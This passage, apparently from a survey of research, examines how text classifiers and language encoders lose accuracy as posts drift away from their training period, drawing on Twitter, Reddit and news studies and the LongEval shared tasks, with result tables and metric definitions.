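The in-time training sets for hate speech contained a larger share of hateful tweets than the out-of-time sets. To measure the effect, Ushio and Camacho-Collados removed tweets from the in-time sets until the label proportions matched. They report the result as a relative gain:

relative gain = (in-time score − out-of-time score) / out-of-time score

When the labels were balanced, the ten encoders' average gain from training on test-period tweets fell by about two fifths, from 5.20% to 3.06%. In points of accuracy, it fell from 4.5 to roughly 2.6.

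Balancing also made the in-time training sets smaller than the out-of-time sets, which put the in-time models at a disadvantage. Some of the lost benefit may be due to having fewer tweets rather than to the changed proportions, so 3.06% may underestimate what the newer tweets contributed.

The average also covers large differences between encoders. Six of the ten kept a relative gain of more than 4%, but the gains of the three large encoders fell to −0.95%, −0.30% and 1.89%, and that of one smaller encoder fell to 0.15%. Ushio and Camacho-Collados do not explain this. With fewer than 2,400 training tweets, the large encoders may have been more sensitive to losing some of them.

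### Names, events and one television show

To see which errors test-period tweets prevent, Ushio and Camacho-Collados counted how often each test tweet was labeled wrongly by a model trained only on older tweets but correctly by one whose training data included test-period tweets. The maximum count was 30, from ten encoders and three training samples. It was reached by 44 tweets in the task of checking what names refer to and by 15 in hate speech detection. The highest count was 28 for entity recognition, 19 for sentiment and 16 for topics.

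The published examples for names fit the explanation well. One tweet mentions Aoki, a character in a Japanese television series, and the model had to say whether the name referred to a manga series. Another mentions Priya, a character in an Indian series, and the model had to say whether the name referred to an actress. Both series were new in 2021, when people wrote the test tweets. A model trained without labelled tweets from that period could hardly have learned how people were using the names.

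These tweets are the most extreme cases, so they show that new names can cause errors, but not that they cause most of them. The 44 tweets are 0.2% of that task's test set, and the 15 hate-speech tweets are 1% of theirs, compared with a loss of 4.5 points. The count also leaves out tweets that the in-time models got wrong and the out-of-time models got right.

For hate speech, both published examples are about contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, collected the tweets by searching for 17 terms, including "MKR", the show's hashtag. They note that many of the tweets they labelled sexist came from viewers of the show. The hashtag was the third most frequent term in those tweets, and "Kat", a contestant's name, was the fifth.

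The test tweets come from only ten days during the show's run, so adding tweets from that period to the training set gives a model many more examples about the same contestants, and perhaps the same episodes. This supports the idea that events matter, but it is little help in estimating how much accuracy a hate-speech classifier loses over a year on posts about many subjects.

The new tweets may also teach a model how the annotators labelled tweets about the show. Both published examples attack contestants, but neither is labelled hateful in the collection. One calls Kat an awful person and welcomes her humiliation. Models trained without test-period tweets always labelled it hateful, while models trained with them never did. Waseem and Hovy labelled some other attacks on individual female contestants sexist, and an outside annotator disagreed with them about several tweets on the show, including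 a complaint about horrible lemon tarts. A model can score better on these test tweets by learning which insults to contestants the annotators did not label hateful, without getting better at recognising sexism elsewhere.

The result may also reflect who wrote the tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in this collection, and one had written 99% of the racist ones. Ushio and Camacho-Collados divided the test tweets at random, so tweets by the same person could appear in both the in-time training set and the test set. If a prolific tweeter was especially active in those ten days, the in-time models could learn that person's style. However, Ushio and Camacho-Collados used only 4,372 of the roughly 17,000 labelled tweets, and each account's share may differ in that subset.

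Wiegand and colleagues also showed how much classifiers depend on the topics in this collection. Removing 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "football", lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7 in random cross-validation. They then applied a classifier trained on the full collection to 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most about 5% were. The collection contains many sexist remarks about female football commentators, so the classifier had learned to associate mentions of the sport with abuse.

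A researcher could test this more directly by training one in-time model on tweets about the cooking show and another on tweets from the same ten days about other subjects, all by people who do not appear in the test set. If only the first model improved on the show's tweets, knowledge of the event would be the likely reason. To test the effect of new names, the researcher could compare the loss on tweets containing names that were new in the test period with the loss on all other tweets. Ushio and Camacho-Collados report neither comparison and caution that one dataset per task may not represent the task as a whole.

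## Following one trained model into later years

Regret compares several models on the same posts, but a company that keeps one classifier running applies the same model to new posts every year. Researchers can study both cases with a table that has a column for each training year and a row for each test year. Huang and Paul used this design in 2018 for document classification, training a model on each period and testing it on all the others, earlier and later. Agarwal and Nenkova used the same design but tested only on later periods, to imitate a deployed classifier.

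### Down a column and along a row

Their social-media data come from Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020), who gathered 2,000 English tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019 for *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*. The tweets are by news organisations and public figures such as musicians and journalists. Two annotators marked the people, organisations and places in each tweet and agreed completely on 78% of tweets.

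The table gives the F1 of RoBERTa models that Agarwal and Nenkova fine-tuned on one year of these tweets at a time.

| Tested on | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | | | |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

Each column follows one model as it gets older, and each row compares models trained on tweets from different years using the same test tweets. On tweets from 2019, the model trained on 2014 tweets scored 77.8 and the model trained on 2018 tweets scored 80.0, so the older labels lowered the score by 2.2 points. This loss isn't visible in the 2014 model's column, where the score rises from 67.5 on 2015 tweets to 77.8 on 2019 tweets. A developer who looked only at that column would conclude that the model had improved with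 age.

The full regret is probably larger than 2.2 points, because Agarwal and Nenkova compared five-year-old labels with labels that were already one year old. They could not train and test on the same year because 2,000 tweets are too few to split into training and test sets.

All four models tested on both 2018 and 2019 tweets scored about ten points higher on the 2019 tweets, so the reason must lie in those tweets or their labels. Twitter's longer character limit is an unlikely cause, since it already applied throughout 2018. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro intended to use 2019 as their test year, and they appear to have checked and corrected its labels once more. The 2019 tweets also contain 2,081 names, compared with 1,460 in 2018, and F1 tends to rise when there are more names to find. If the 2014 model had equal precision and recall on the 2018 tweets, and it found the same share of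 names and made the same number of false alarms on the 2019 tweets, its F1 would rise from 67.8 to 71.2, about a third of the actual increase.

### Deterioration and adaptation scores

Agarwal and Nenkova summarise each table in two numbers. As before, S(a → b) is the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period b.

deterioration score = average of S(a → b) − S(a → a + 1), over all a and all b later than a + 1

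adaptation score = average of S(a → b) − S(first → b), over all b and all a after the first period and before b

The deterioration score compares each model's later results with its result in the first period after training, and is negative if models get worse. The adaptation score compares each model with the one trained on the oldest data, using the same test texts, and is positive if newer labels help. With six periods, each score is an average of ten differences. A second version of both scores compares only neighbouring periods. Agarwal and Nenkova consider this version less stable because less time has passed.

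The table gives their results for RoBERTa on four tasks. All except names in tweets use three-year periods. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

| Task | Years | Oldest model, first test | Oldest model, last test | Newest model, last test | Deterioration score | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.2 | 1.4* |
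| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 2.5* | 2.5* |
| Capital letters in news text | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | −1.1 | 0.4* |
| Newspaper section of an article | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | −3.7* | 5.8* |

Whether models deteriorated depended on the task. They got clearly worse at assigning articles to newspaper sections and better at recognising negative reviews. Agarwal and Nenkova suggest that changes in vocabulary and facts do not harm every task, because some tasks can be solved without that information. Newer labels, however, helped in all four tasks. The encoder also mattered. With GloVe vectors instead of RoBERTa, the deterioration score for tweets was −1.3.

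The positive deterioration score for tweets depends entirely on 2019. Four of the ten differences involve that year, and without them the average falls from 3.2 to −0.5. The adaptation score barely changes without 2019, going from 1.4 to 1.6, because it compares models on the same tweets, so an unusual test year affects them all. All ten adaptation differences are positive. The significance test treats the ten differences as independent, although many of them share a score, so it probably somewhat overstates the certainty of the results.

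### One test year or several

Most earlier studies varied the training period and tested only on the latest period. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro did this and found that F1 on the 2019 tweets generally rose as the training year got closer to 2019. Agarwal and Nenkova object that such a study covers only one test period. It can show that newer labels help on that period's posts, but not whether any model has deteriorated, which requires at least two test periods.

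Luu and colleagues guard against the opposite mistake of confusing a model's ageing with the difficulty of a test year. The tweets from 2019 illustrate the problem. The columns alone suggest that RoBERTa gets better at recognising names as its labels get older, but in every row the oldest labels gave the lowest score.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. To estimate the error rate its users will see next year, a company needs the columns, which include any change in difficulty. It needs the rows to decide whether to pay for new labels.

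Even a complete table of later test years cannot fully separate ageing from difficulty. Suppose every score is 80 minus 2 points for each year between training and testing. The obvious explanation is that models lose 2 points a year. But the scores would be exactly the same if models did not age at all, each year's test posts were 2 points harder than the last, and each year's training posts were 2 points more useful:

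80 − 2(b − a) = 80 − 2b + 2a

Testing on earlier posts can help decide between these explanations. A model trained on newer posts should also do better on old posts if newer posts are more useful for training, but worse if people's posts have changed. Huang and Paul's design includes these tests, but Agarwal and Nenkova's does not. Luu and colleagues' results suggest that politicians' tweets did change, because the model trained on 2020 tweets did far worse on tweets from 2015 than the model trained on tweets from that year.

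### Accuracy by temporal gap

Alkhalifa and colleagues tested every combination of training year and test year, including test years before the training year, on their collections of tweets about gender equality, general tweets and book reviews. The classifiers had to decide whether a tweet supported or opposed gender equality, whether a general tweet was positive or negative, and whether a review gave a book five stars or one. The labels came from hashtags for the gender-equality tweets, emojis and emoticons for the general tweets, and the reviewers' own ratings for the reviews. The training sets were large, with about 20,000 to 75,000 texts for each year.

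To summarise the tables, Alkhalifa and colleagues grouped the scores by temporal gap and averaged macro-F1 within each group:

P(G) = average of S(a → a + G), over all training years a for which year a + G is also in the collection

A gap of 0 means training and testing on the same year, and a negative gap means testing on older texts.

| Collection | Tests on later years | Tests on earlier years |
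|---|---|---|
| Gender equality, 2014–2019 | BERT lost more than 10% over five years | BERT lost more than 15% over five years |
| General tweets, 2013–2020 | Small losses | Small losses, though BERT was fairly stable |
| Book reviews, 2000–2018 | No loss, and some of the best results at gaps of 11 years or more | Losses that grew with the gap |

Static and contextual embeddings followed broadly similar trends, as did different types of classifier. The combination of embedding and classifier that did best on texts from its training year usually remained best on later ones. Alkhalifa and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model by its same-year score. This advice did not hold for the disaster tweets that Karimi and colleagues studied, where the ranking of models changed on later tweets.

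The results for large gaps are less reliable because they come from fewer pairs of years. A collection that covers N years has N − |G| pairs with a gap of G. For gender equality, six pairs have a gap of 0, but only one has a gap of five years, from 2014 to 2019. The loss of more than 10% therefore comes from one training year and one test year, with no other pair to balance the result if 2019 was unusual.

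Averaging can also give a misleading trend because the test years differ for each gap. The method gives the following averages for the RoBERTa scores for names in tweets.

| Temporal gap | Pairs of years | Share of pairs tested on 2019 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 20% | 71.7 |
| 2 years | 4 | 25% | 71.9 |
| 3 years | 3 | 33% | 71.8 |
| 4 years | 2 | 50% | 73.1 |
| 5 years | 1 | 100% | 77.8 |

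The averages rise as a model's labels get older because the high-scoring tweets from 2019 make up more and more of the test data, not because the model does better. One solution is to calculate the regret for each pair first, by comparing each model with the one trained on the test year, and then average the regrets for each gap. Alkhalifa and colleagues had the scores to do this, but instead compared the average for each gap with the average for gap 0.

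The same effect may explain the surprising result for book reviews. When the gap is at least 11 years, all the test reviews date from 2011 or later. Alkhalifa and colleagues think the reviews' shrinking vocabulary made the later ones easier to classify. Old models could then score well on them and still do worse than a newly trained model, so the good scores are not evidence that old labels were as useful as new ones.

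Alkhalifa and colleagues attribute the fall for gender equality to changing opinions and vocabulary, but mislabeled tweets are another possible cause. Hashtags determined which tweets counted as support, and people can start using a hashtag ironically or to attack the other side. If a classifier judged such a mislabeled tweet correctly, its answer would be counted as an error.

### Predicting accuracy from shared words

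Alkhalifa and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict these scores from the texts alone, without new labels. Their preferred measure, the familiarity score, had correlations with macro-F1 that were all between about 0.5 and 0.6. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in F1 across pairs of years that the measure accounts for, which is roughly a quarter to a third.

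The Jaccard index, another measure of overlap, divides the number of words that two years share by the number that occur in either of them. If each year has 10,000 distinct words and they share 6,000, the index is 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43. The Jaccard index had a higher correlation than familiarity for gender equality (0.73) and book reviews (0.66), but its correlation for general tweets was only 0.29. Alkhalifa and colleagues prefer familiarity because it was more consistent, but a developer with a new collection could not know in advance which measure would work better.

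These correlations are also with the score itself, not with the amount of accuracy lost. To estimate how many points are lost for a given fall in familiarity, a developer would need to fit a line using labelled posts from several pairs of years, and those same posts could be used to measure the loss directly. Word overlap is more useful as a warning that it may be time to label some new posts.

### The LongEval sentiment task of 2023

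LongEval is a series of shared tasks at CLEF, a European conference on evaluating search and language systems. The organisers provide data, teams submit predictions, and everyone's results are comparable. In 2023 one of the tasks was to classify tweets as positive or negative. Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab*, describe a training set of 49,608 tweets from February 2014 to December 2016 and three test sets of 908 tweets each:

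- **Within-period:** tweets from 2016
- **Short-term:** tweets from 2018
- **Long-term:** tweets from January to August 2021

The organisers took the same number of tweets from each month of a test period and balanced the sets by sentiment and length. They left out tweets longer than 140 characters in every year, so the higher character limit could not affect the results. This makes the years easier to compare, but it also makes the later test sets less like the tweets people were posting.

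Teams were ranked mainly by macro-F1. The organisers also calculated the relative performance drop:

relative performance drop = (F1 on the later set − F1 on the within-period set) / F1 on the within-period set

For example, a fall from 80 to 72 gives −10%. The measure is useful only together with F1, because a program that guesses at random scores about 50 in every period and so has a drop of about zero.

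Four teams took part. The winning system was a fine-tuned version of T5 (Medina-Alias and Şimşek, 2023, *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*). The runner-up among the teams used an encoder pretrained on tweets, put the year in front of each tweet, and added self-labelling (Ninalga, 2023, *Keeping in Time*). The table compares the three best teams with the organisers' RoBERTa baseline.

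| System | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | Drop to 2018 | Drop to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medina-Alias and Şimşek | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 | −8.6% | −5.5% |
| RoBERTa baseline | 74.6 | 68.4 | 65.5 | −8.3% | −12.2% |
| Ninalga | 72.5 | 67.7 | 67.5 | −6.6% | −6.8% |
| Team "saroyehun" | 72.0 | 66.7 | 68.7 | −7.3% | −4.6% |

(The published leaderboard gives Ninalga's 2021 score as 65.5, the same as the baseline's. The system's average score and average drop both imply 67.5.)

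All four systems scored about 5 to 6 points lower on the 2018 tweets than on the 2016 tweets. With 908 tweets in each set, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores did not consistently fall further by 2021. Two systems did better on the 2021 tweets than on the 2018 tweets, but chance could explain the gains.

The order of the systems is uncertain for the same reason. The baseline had the highest scores on the first two test sets and finished behind T5 only because of the third. Medina-Alias and Şimşek report another RoBERTa run that scored 68.7 on the 2021 tweets, 3.2 points more than the official baseline, but did worse on the other two sets.

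All LongEval systems trained on tweets from 2014 to 2016, so LongEval fills in only one column of the table and cannot show whether the 2018 tweets were harder or the labels had become outdated. Medina-Alias and Şimşek looked for changes in topic and found that news made up 8.4% of the 2021 tweets, compared with 4.5% in 2016, probably because of the pandemic. Other common topics changed less. The increase in news does not explain why scores had already fallen by 2018, when news made up only 3.6% of tweets.

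Another complication is that the training labels were automatic, taken from the emoji collection of Yin and colleagues, while five people judged each test tweet. When Yin and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on 731 tweets, the two disagreed about whether a tweet was positive or negative in only 28 cases, but people considered another 122 of the tweets neutral. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. For more than a fifth of the tweets annotated for LongEval, only two of the five annotators chose the winning label.

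Before the official test, the teams could practise on other tweets from 2016 and 2018 that had emoji labels. The baseline scored 78.8 on the 2016 practice tweets, 4.2 points more than on the 2016 official test tweets. Changing the labelling method may therefore have lowered the score almost as much as two years did. The baseline also lost less between 2016 and 2018 on the practice tweets, 2.7 points compared with 6.2 on the official test, but with sets of this size the two losses are not clearly different.

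### LongEval since 2023

For 2024 the organisers chose a harder task with three labels, for tweets that accept that people are changing the climate, deny it or are neutral. Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues (2024), in *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab*, used 35,739 training tweets from 2009 to 2011, labelled by a BERT model, and test tweets labelled by people. No team submitted a system, so the only results are the organisers' own. The table gives macro-F1 for the two standard encoders on test sets of 1,074 tweets each.

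| Encoder | 2011 | 2015 | January 2018 – September 2019 | Drop to 2015 | Drop to 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | −10.8% | −15.5% |
| BERT | 61.4 | 56.9 | 53.6 | −7.3% | −12.6% |

Here the loss of accuracy did grow with the gap between the training and test periods. The organisers had sampled equal numbers of tweets with each automatic label from every month, so a change in the balance of opinion is unlikely to be the main reason. Both encoders date from 2018 or 2019, so a developer in 2011 could not have used them and might have seen a larger fall.

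LongEval has not included a task on classifying posts since then. The 2025 edition had two search tasks, one on web pages and one on scientific articles (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025, *LongEval at CLEF 2025*). CLEF describes the 2026 edition as focusing on scholarly search and models of the people who use it.

The newest labelled posts in any of these year-by-year comparisons are the LongEval tweets from August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Reddit study by Ahmed and colleagues has newer posts, but it does not follow one model from year to year. AI-written posts therefore cannot have caused any of the falls in this section, and the comparisons do not show how well a classifier trained before 2022 works on such posts.

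## Whether newer or larger embedding models lose less accuracy

A developer who cannot pay for new labels might try a better encoder to reduce the accuracy lost on later posts. Newer encoders usually have more parameters than older ones and are pretrained on more text, including more recent text, so comparing a newer encoder with an older one rarely shows which of these differences mattered.

### Random, static and contextual vectors

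Agarwal and Nenkova tested whether pretraining matters by training a network whose word vectors started as random numbers, so it had no information about words outside its labelled tweets. The table compares this network with four pretrained alternatives on finding names in tweets. They combined ELMo, an early contextual encoder, with GloVe. The deterioration score is the average change in F1 as a model gets older, and the adaptation score is the average gain from newer labels. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

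| Word vectors | 2014 labels, 2015 tweets | 2014 labels, 2019 tweets | 2018 labels, 2019 tweets | Deterioration score | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 | −6.6* | 6.4* |
| GloVe | 55.2 | 54.1 | 63.0 | −1.3 | 4.1* |
| GloVe and ELMo | 59.6 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 0.7 | 1.5* |
| BERT | 64.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 2.7 | 1.1* |
| RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.2 | 1.4* |

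Only the network with random vectors got significantly worse, losing more than half its F1 between 2015 and 2019. If a name is not in the labelled tweets, training never adjusts its random vector, whereas GloVe already places many such names near similar ones. The other four deterioration scores could be due to chance, although a test on ten differences can easily miss a small decline. Without the unusual 2019 tweets, even RoBERTa's score is slightly negative (−0.5), and GloVe's is −2.0.

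Newer labels added 4.1 points on average with GloVe but only 1.1 to 1.5 points with the contextual encoders, so old labels lowered performance less with better encoders.

This pattern did not hold for every task. When models assigned articles to newspaper sections, the deterioration score was −5.7 with random vectors, −2.7 with GloVe, −4.6 with BERT and −3.7 with RoBERTa, all significant. All three pretrained models lost less than random vectors, but GloVe, the oldest, lost least. In the Reddit study by Ahmed and colleagues, frozen MentalBERT embeddings lost more accuracy on later users than simple word frequencies did.

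A better encoder can still help even if it loses just as much accuracy, because it starts from a higher score. With GloVe and labels from 2014, F1 on the 2019 tweets was 54.1. Switching to labels from 2018 raised it to 63.0, while switching to RoBERTa with the 2014 labels raised it to 77.8. For newspaper sections, the two changes helped about equally, raising the score from 68.4 to 78.1 with newer labels and to 78.2 with RoBERTa.

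### Model size

Agarwal and Nenkova also compared three sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. The smallest of each is a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one. The table shows F1 for names in the 2019 tweets.

| Encoder | Parameters | 2014 labels | 2018 labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, distilled | 65 million | 60.0 | 69.0 | 9.0 |
| BERT, base | 110 million | 65.6 | 72.1 | 6.5 |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 71.7 | 76.2 | 4.5 |
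| RoBERTa, distilled | 82 million | 67.2 | 70.8 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa, base | 125 million | 73.6 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa, large | 355 million | 77.8 | 80.0 | 2.2 |

Larger models lose less accuracy when trained on old labels. Over all test years, BERT's adaptation score falls from 3.5 to 2.2 to 1.1 as the model gets larger. RoBERTa's falls from 1.9 to 0.3, then rises to 1.4, so the advantage of the largest model is less certain. Agarwal and Nenkova suggest that small models memorise less during pretraining and therefore depend more on the labelled tweets.

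Results for hate speech are similar. Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested base and large versions of three encoders, and each large version gained less from test-period labels than its base version did. The difference was clear for BERTweet (5.9% for base, 2.9% for large) but negligible for the 2022 TimeLM (5.0% and 4.9%).

Size made no such difference in *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which studied language models rather than classifiers. The paper compared models with 287 million and 448 million parameters on news articles from up to two years after their training text. The larger model had about 5.5% lower perplexity, but its perplexity rose just as fast as the articles got newer. By late 2019, a small model trained on up-to-date text predicted the articles better than the large model trained on old text.

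These findings may be compatible. BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining text covers most of the years the test tweets come from, so a larger encoder could have memorised more of the names in those tweets. The models in *Mind the Gap* were not trained on any text from the test period. If this explains the difference, a larger encoder would help with names already in its pretraining text but not with names that became known afterwards.

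### Continued pretraining on newer text

Continued pretraining on recent posts would be a convenient remedy if it worked, because unlabelled posts are easy to collect. Luu and colleagues tested this with 12 million random tweets from 2015 to 2020. They trained GPT-2 further on the tweets from either 2015 or 2020, then fine-tuned it to classify politicians' tweets by party. The table shows macro-F1.

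| Labels from | Continued pretraining | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2015 | 2015 tweets | 92.2 | 47.5 |
| 2015 | 2020 tweets | 90.9 | 50.8 |
| 2020 | None | 45.8 | 78.0 |
| 2020 | 2015 tweets | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| 2020 | 2020 tweets | 44.2 | 78.3 |

Tweets from the right year helped slightly in every case. But for the classifier trained on 2015 labels, unlabelled tweets from 2020 recovered only 2.4 of the 29.6 points that labels from 2020 would have recovered. An encoder can learn from unlabelled tweets that people now use a slogan, but not directly which party's politicians use it.

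Continued pretraining helped much more with classifying scientific terms, but nearly all the benefit came from training on more scientific text rather than on recent text. With labels from 1980–1999, macro-F1 on terms from 2010–2016 was 57.2. It rose to 66.8 after further training on scientific text from 2010–2016, and to 66.4 after further training on scientific text from 1980–1999.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared encoders whose pretraining text included the test period with encoders whose pretraining text did not. The table shows how much each group gained from test-period labels, as a percentage of its score without them. If recent pretraining text could replace recent labels, the first group would gain much less.

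| Task | Encoders with text from the test period | Other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names and their types | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Checking what a name refers to | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Assigning topics | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The two groups gained about the same on names, but the encoders with recent text gained more on topics. The comparison is rough because the first group had only four encoders and the second six, and they differed in size and training. The second group also includes an encoder with tweets up to December 2020, four months into the test period for two of the tasks. The hate-speech results are easier to interpret because all ten encoders had pretraining text from years after the test tweets of March 2015, and this task still had the largest loss.

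Continued pretraining on very little text can reduce accuracy. When Agarwal and Nenkova used only the 2,000 tweets from each later year for this pretraining, accuracy on names fell drastically. They then fine-tuned the encoder on the old labels both before and after the extra pretraining. This raised F1 by an average of 0.8 points for BERT but lowered it by 0.8 for RoBERTa. They note that the method would have appeared to work well if they had tested it only on 2019 tweets.

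### Month-by-month pretraining on Reddit

The most detailed experiment on the timing of pretraining text used Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) made 36 versions of BERT, each trained further on one million comments posted in two news communities during a single month. They trained a control version on one million comments from all 36 months. The task was to identify which of five political communities a comment came from, so random guessing would score 20 out of 100.

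The table gives the average macro-F1 over all 36 test months for classifiers with 20,000 labelled comments.

| Continued pretraining | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| News comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| News comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Labels from the test month added more than two points in every row, but unlabelled comments from that month added almost nothing beyond the gain from using comments from all months. With only 2,000 labels, continued pretraining helped much more, adding about three points to each score, but which months the comments came from still made no clear difference.

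The timing of the training data did affect how well BERT predicted hidden tokens. Training on a million news comments from all months reduced perplexity on political comments from 19.5 to 8.4, and using comments from the test month instead reduced it by about another 1%. Röttger and Pierrehumbert compared the two versions token by token to find the source of this last improvement. Names of people, places and organisations made up less than 5% of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37% of the improvement. One of the word pieces whose prediction improved most was the end of "Kavanaugh". It appeared in a name in 107 of 5,000 test comments in September 2018, around Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and in no more than nine comments in any month after December.

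Knowing these names did not help much with the task, because all the communities discussed the same news. Among the tenth of name tokens that had improved most, Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that two thirds of the corresponding word pieces occurred in more than one community in the same month. The rest were rare, appearing in an average of 1.3 comments. For example, when Donald Trump dismissed his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, a user in one community expressed sympathy for Tillerson and a user in another insulted him, so the clue to each user's community was their attitude towards him rather than his name.

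The result depends on the task. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect recent text to help more when an event matters to only one class, such as a local story when the task is to recognise regional news sites. They also expect it to help more over decades, when language changes as well as the news. Their test is limited because the original BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia text that overlapped with most of the test period, so even the version without extra pretraining was not really out of date.

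### Higher perplexity without lower accuracy

*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) trained RoBERTa further on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then added 4.2 million new tweets every three months to produce a series of Twitter encoders. It tested each version on separate tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021. Perplexity rose by almost 10% in the year after a version's last training tweets.

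On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, the version from early 2020 had a perplexity of 5.14, compared with 4.46 for the newest version. The newest version had also trained on 29 million more tweets, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for its advantage, because it was only about 1% better than the older version on tweets from early 2020 but 13% better on those from late 2021.

A rise of 10% does not mean that a classifier will make 10% more errors. Perplexity depends on the average log probability of all tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens can raise it considerably. Suppose 2% of the tokens in this year's posts are new names, and the encoder considers each of them 100 times less likely than last year's names. If nothing else has changed, perplexity is multiplied by

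exp(0.02 × ln 100) = exp(0.092) ≈ 1.10

The other 98% of the tokens are as predictable as before. A sentiment classifier that relies on words like "love" and "awful" would be just as accurate, but a program that labels the new names could get many wrong. Accuracy can also fall without perplexity rising, for example if two parties swap slogans and the same words remain equally common overall.

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues trained one language model on text up to September 2017 and a control on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. The first model's perplexity on articles from those two years was 6% to 16% higher than the control's, depending on the collection. The first model had a perplexity of about 110 on 287 words that had recently appeared or become much more common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words.

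The effect of older training text on a task depended on whether the input contained the answer. In one test, models had to name the holders of government offices in 2019 from memory, and those trained on older text were much less accurate. In another, models received a news article from 2009 and a question about it. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47.

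Classifying a post is more like the first test when the label depends on knowing who somebody is, and more like the second when the post contains enough clues. Short posts give an encoder fewer clues. In news articles, the older model's perplexity for newly common words fell from about 695 at the first mention to 76 at the second, provided the first mention was still within the text the model could process, but few tweets mention a name twice.

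### Language models pretrained on a single year

The models in *Mind the Gap* and the TimeLMs are now several years old, but newer experiments confirm that language models predict text from other years less well. Thomas and colleagues pretrained separate models with 411 million parameters on each year of their three web collections. Unlike continued pretraining, this leaves no older text in the model. They then calculated an excess loss for each pair of years:

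ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t for a model pretrained on year s, measured as the average negative log probability per token. The excess loss is the language-modelling counterpart of regret. An excess loss of 0.05 means about 5% higher perplexity.

The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It was also larger for models older than the text than for models newer than the text. One likely reason is that people keep mentioning an event after it happens but cannot mention it before. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found the same asymmetry on Reddit and gave a similar explanation, that words for a topic often appear in a burst and then fade slowly.

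Classifiers do not always follow this pattern. In the party classification task of Luu and colleagues, classifiers trained on new labels lost more accuracy on old tweets than those trained on old labels lost on new tweets. The asymmetry in language modelling therefore cannot be used to predict which direction is harder for a given set of labels.

A developer who pretrains an encoder also has to decide how much old text to keep. Thomas and colleagues compared models pretrained on all web text up to a cutoff year with models pretrained on only the last five years of it. The models trained only on recent text usually had lower perplexity on the next year's web pages and biomedical papers, but they had no clear advantage on arXiv papers, which are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Thomas and colleagues suggest giving older text less weight rather than discarding it. They measured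 perplexity, not accuracy on labelled posts, so the results do not show how many classification errors an older encoder would cause.

### Embedding models from 2025 and 2026

In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 general-purpose embedding models found technical documents for 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The questions were about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. The models searched the same ten software repositories as they stood in October 2024 and in October 2025. Between those dates, LangChain's own repository lost two thirds of its documents, and other projects began to cover some of the same material.

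A language model judged which documents in each version supported the known answers. The table shows a ranking score and recall for some of the embedding models and for BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method. The ranking score is higher when the first ten results cover more of the answer. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 50 results.

| Model | Ranking score, 2024 | Ranking score, 2025 | Recall, 2024 | Recall, 2025 |
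|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.187 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.442 | 0.411 | 0.362 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.436 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.432 | 0.424 |
| E5 Mistral, 7 billion | 0.464 | 0.434 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Jina v4 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
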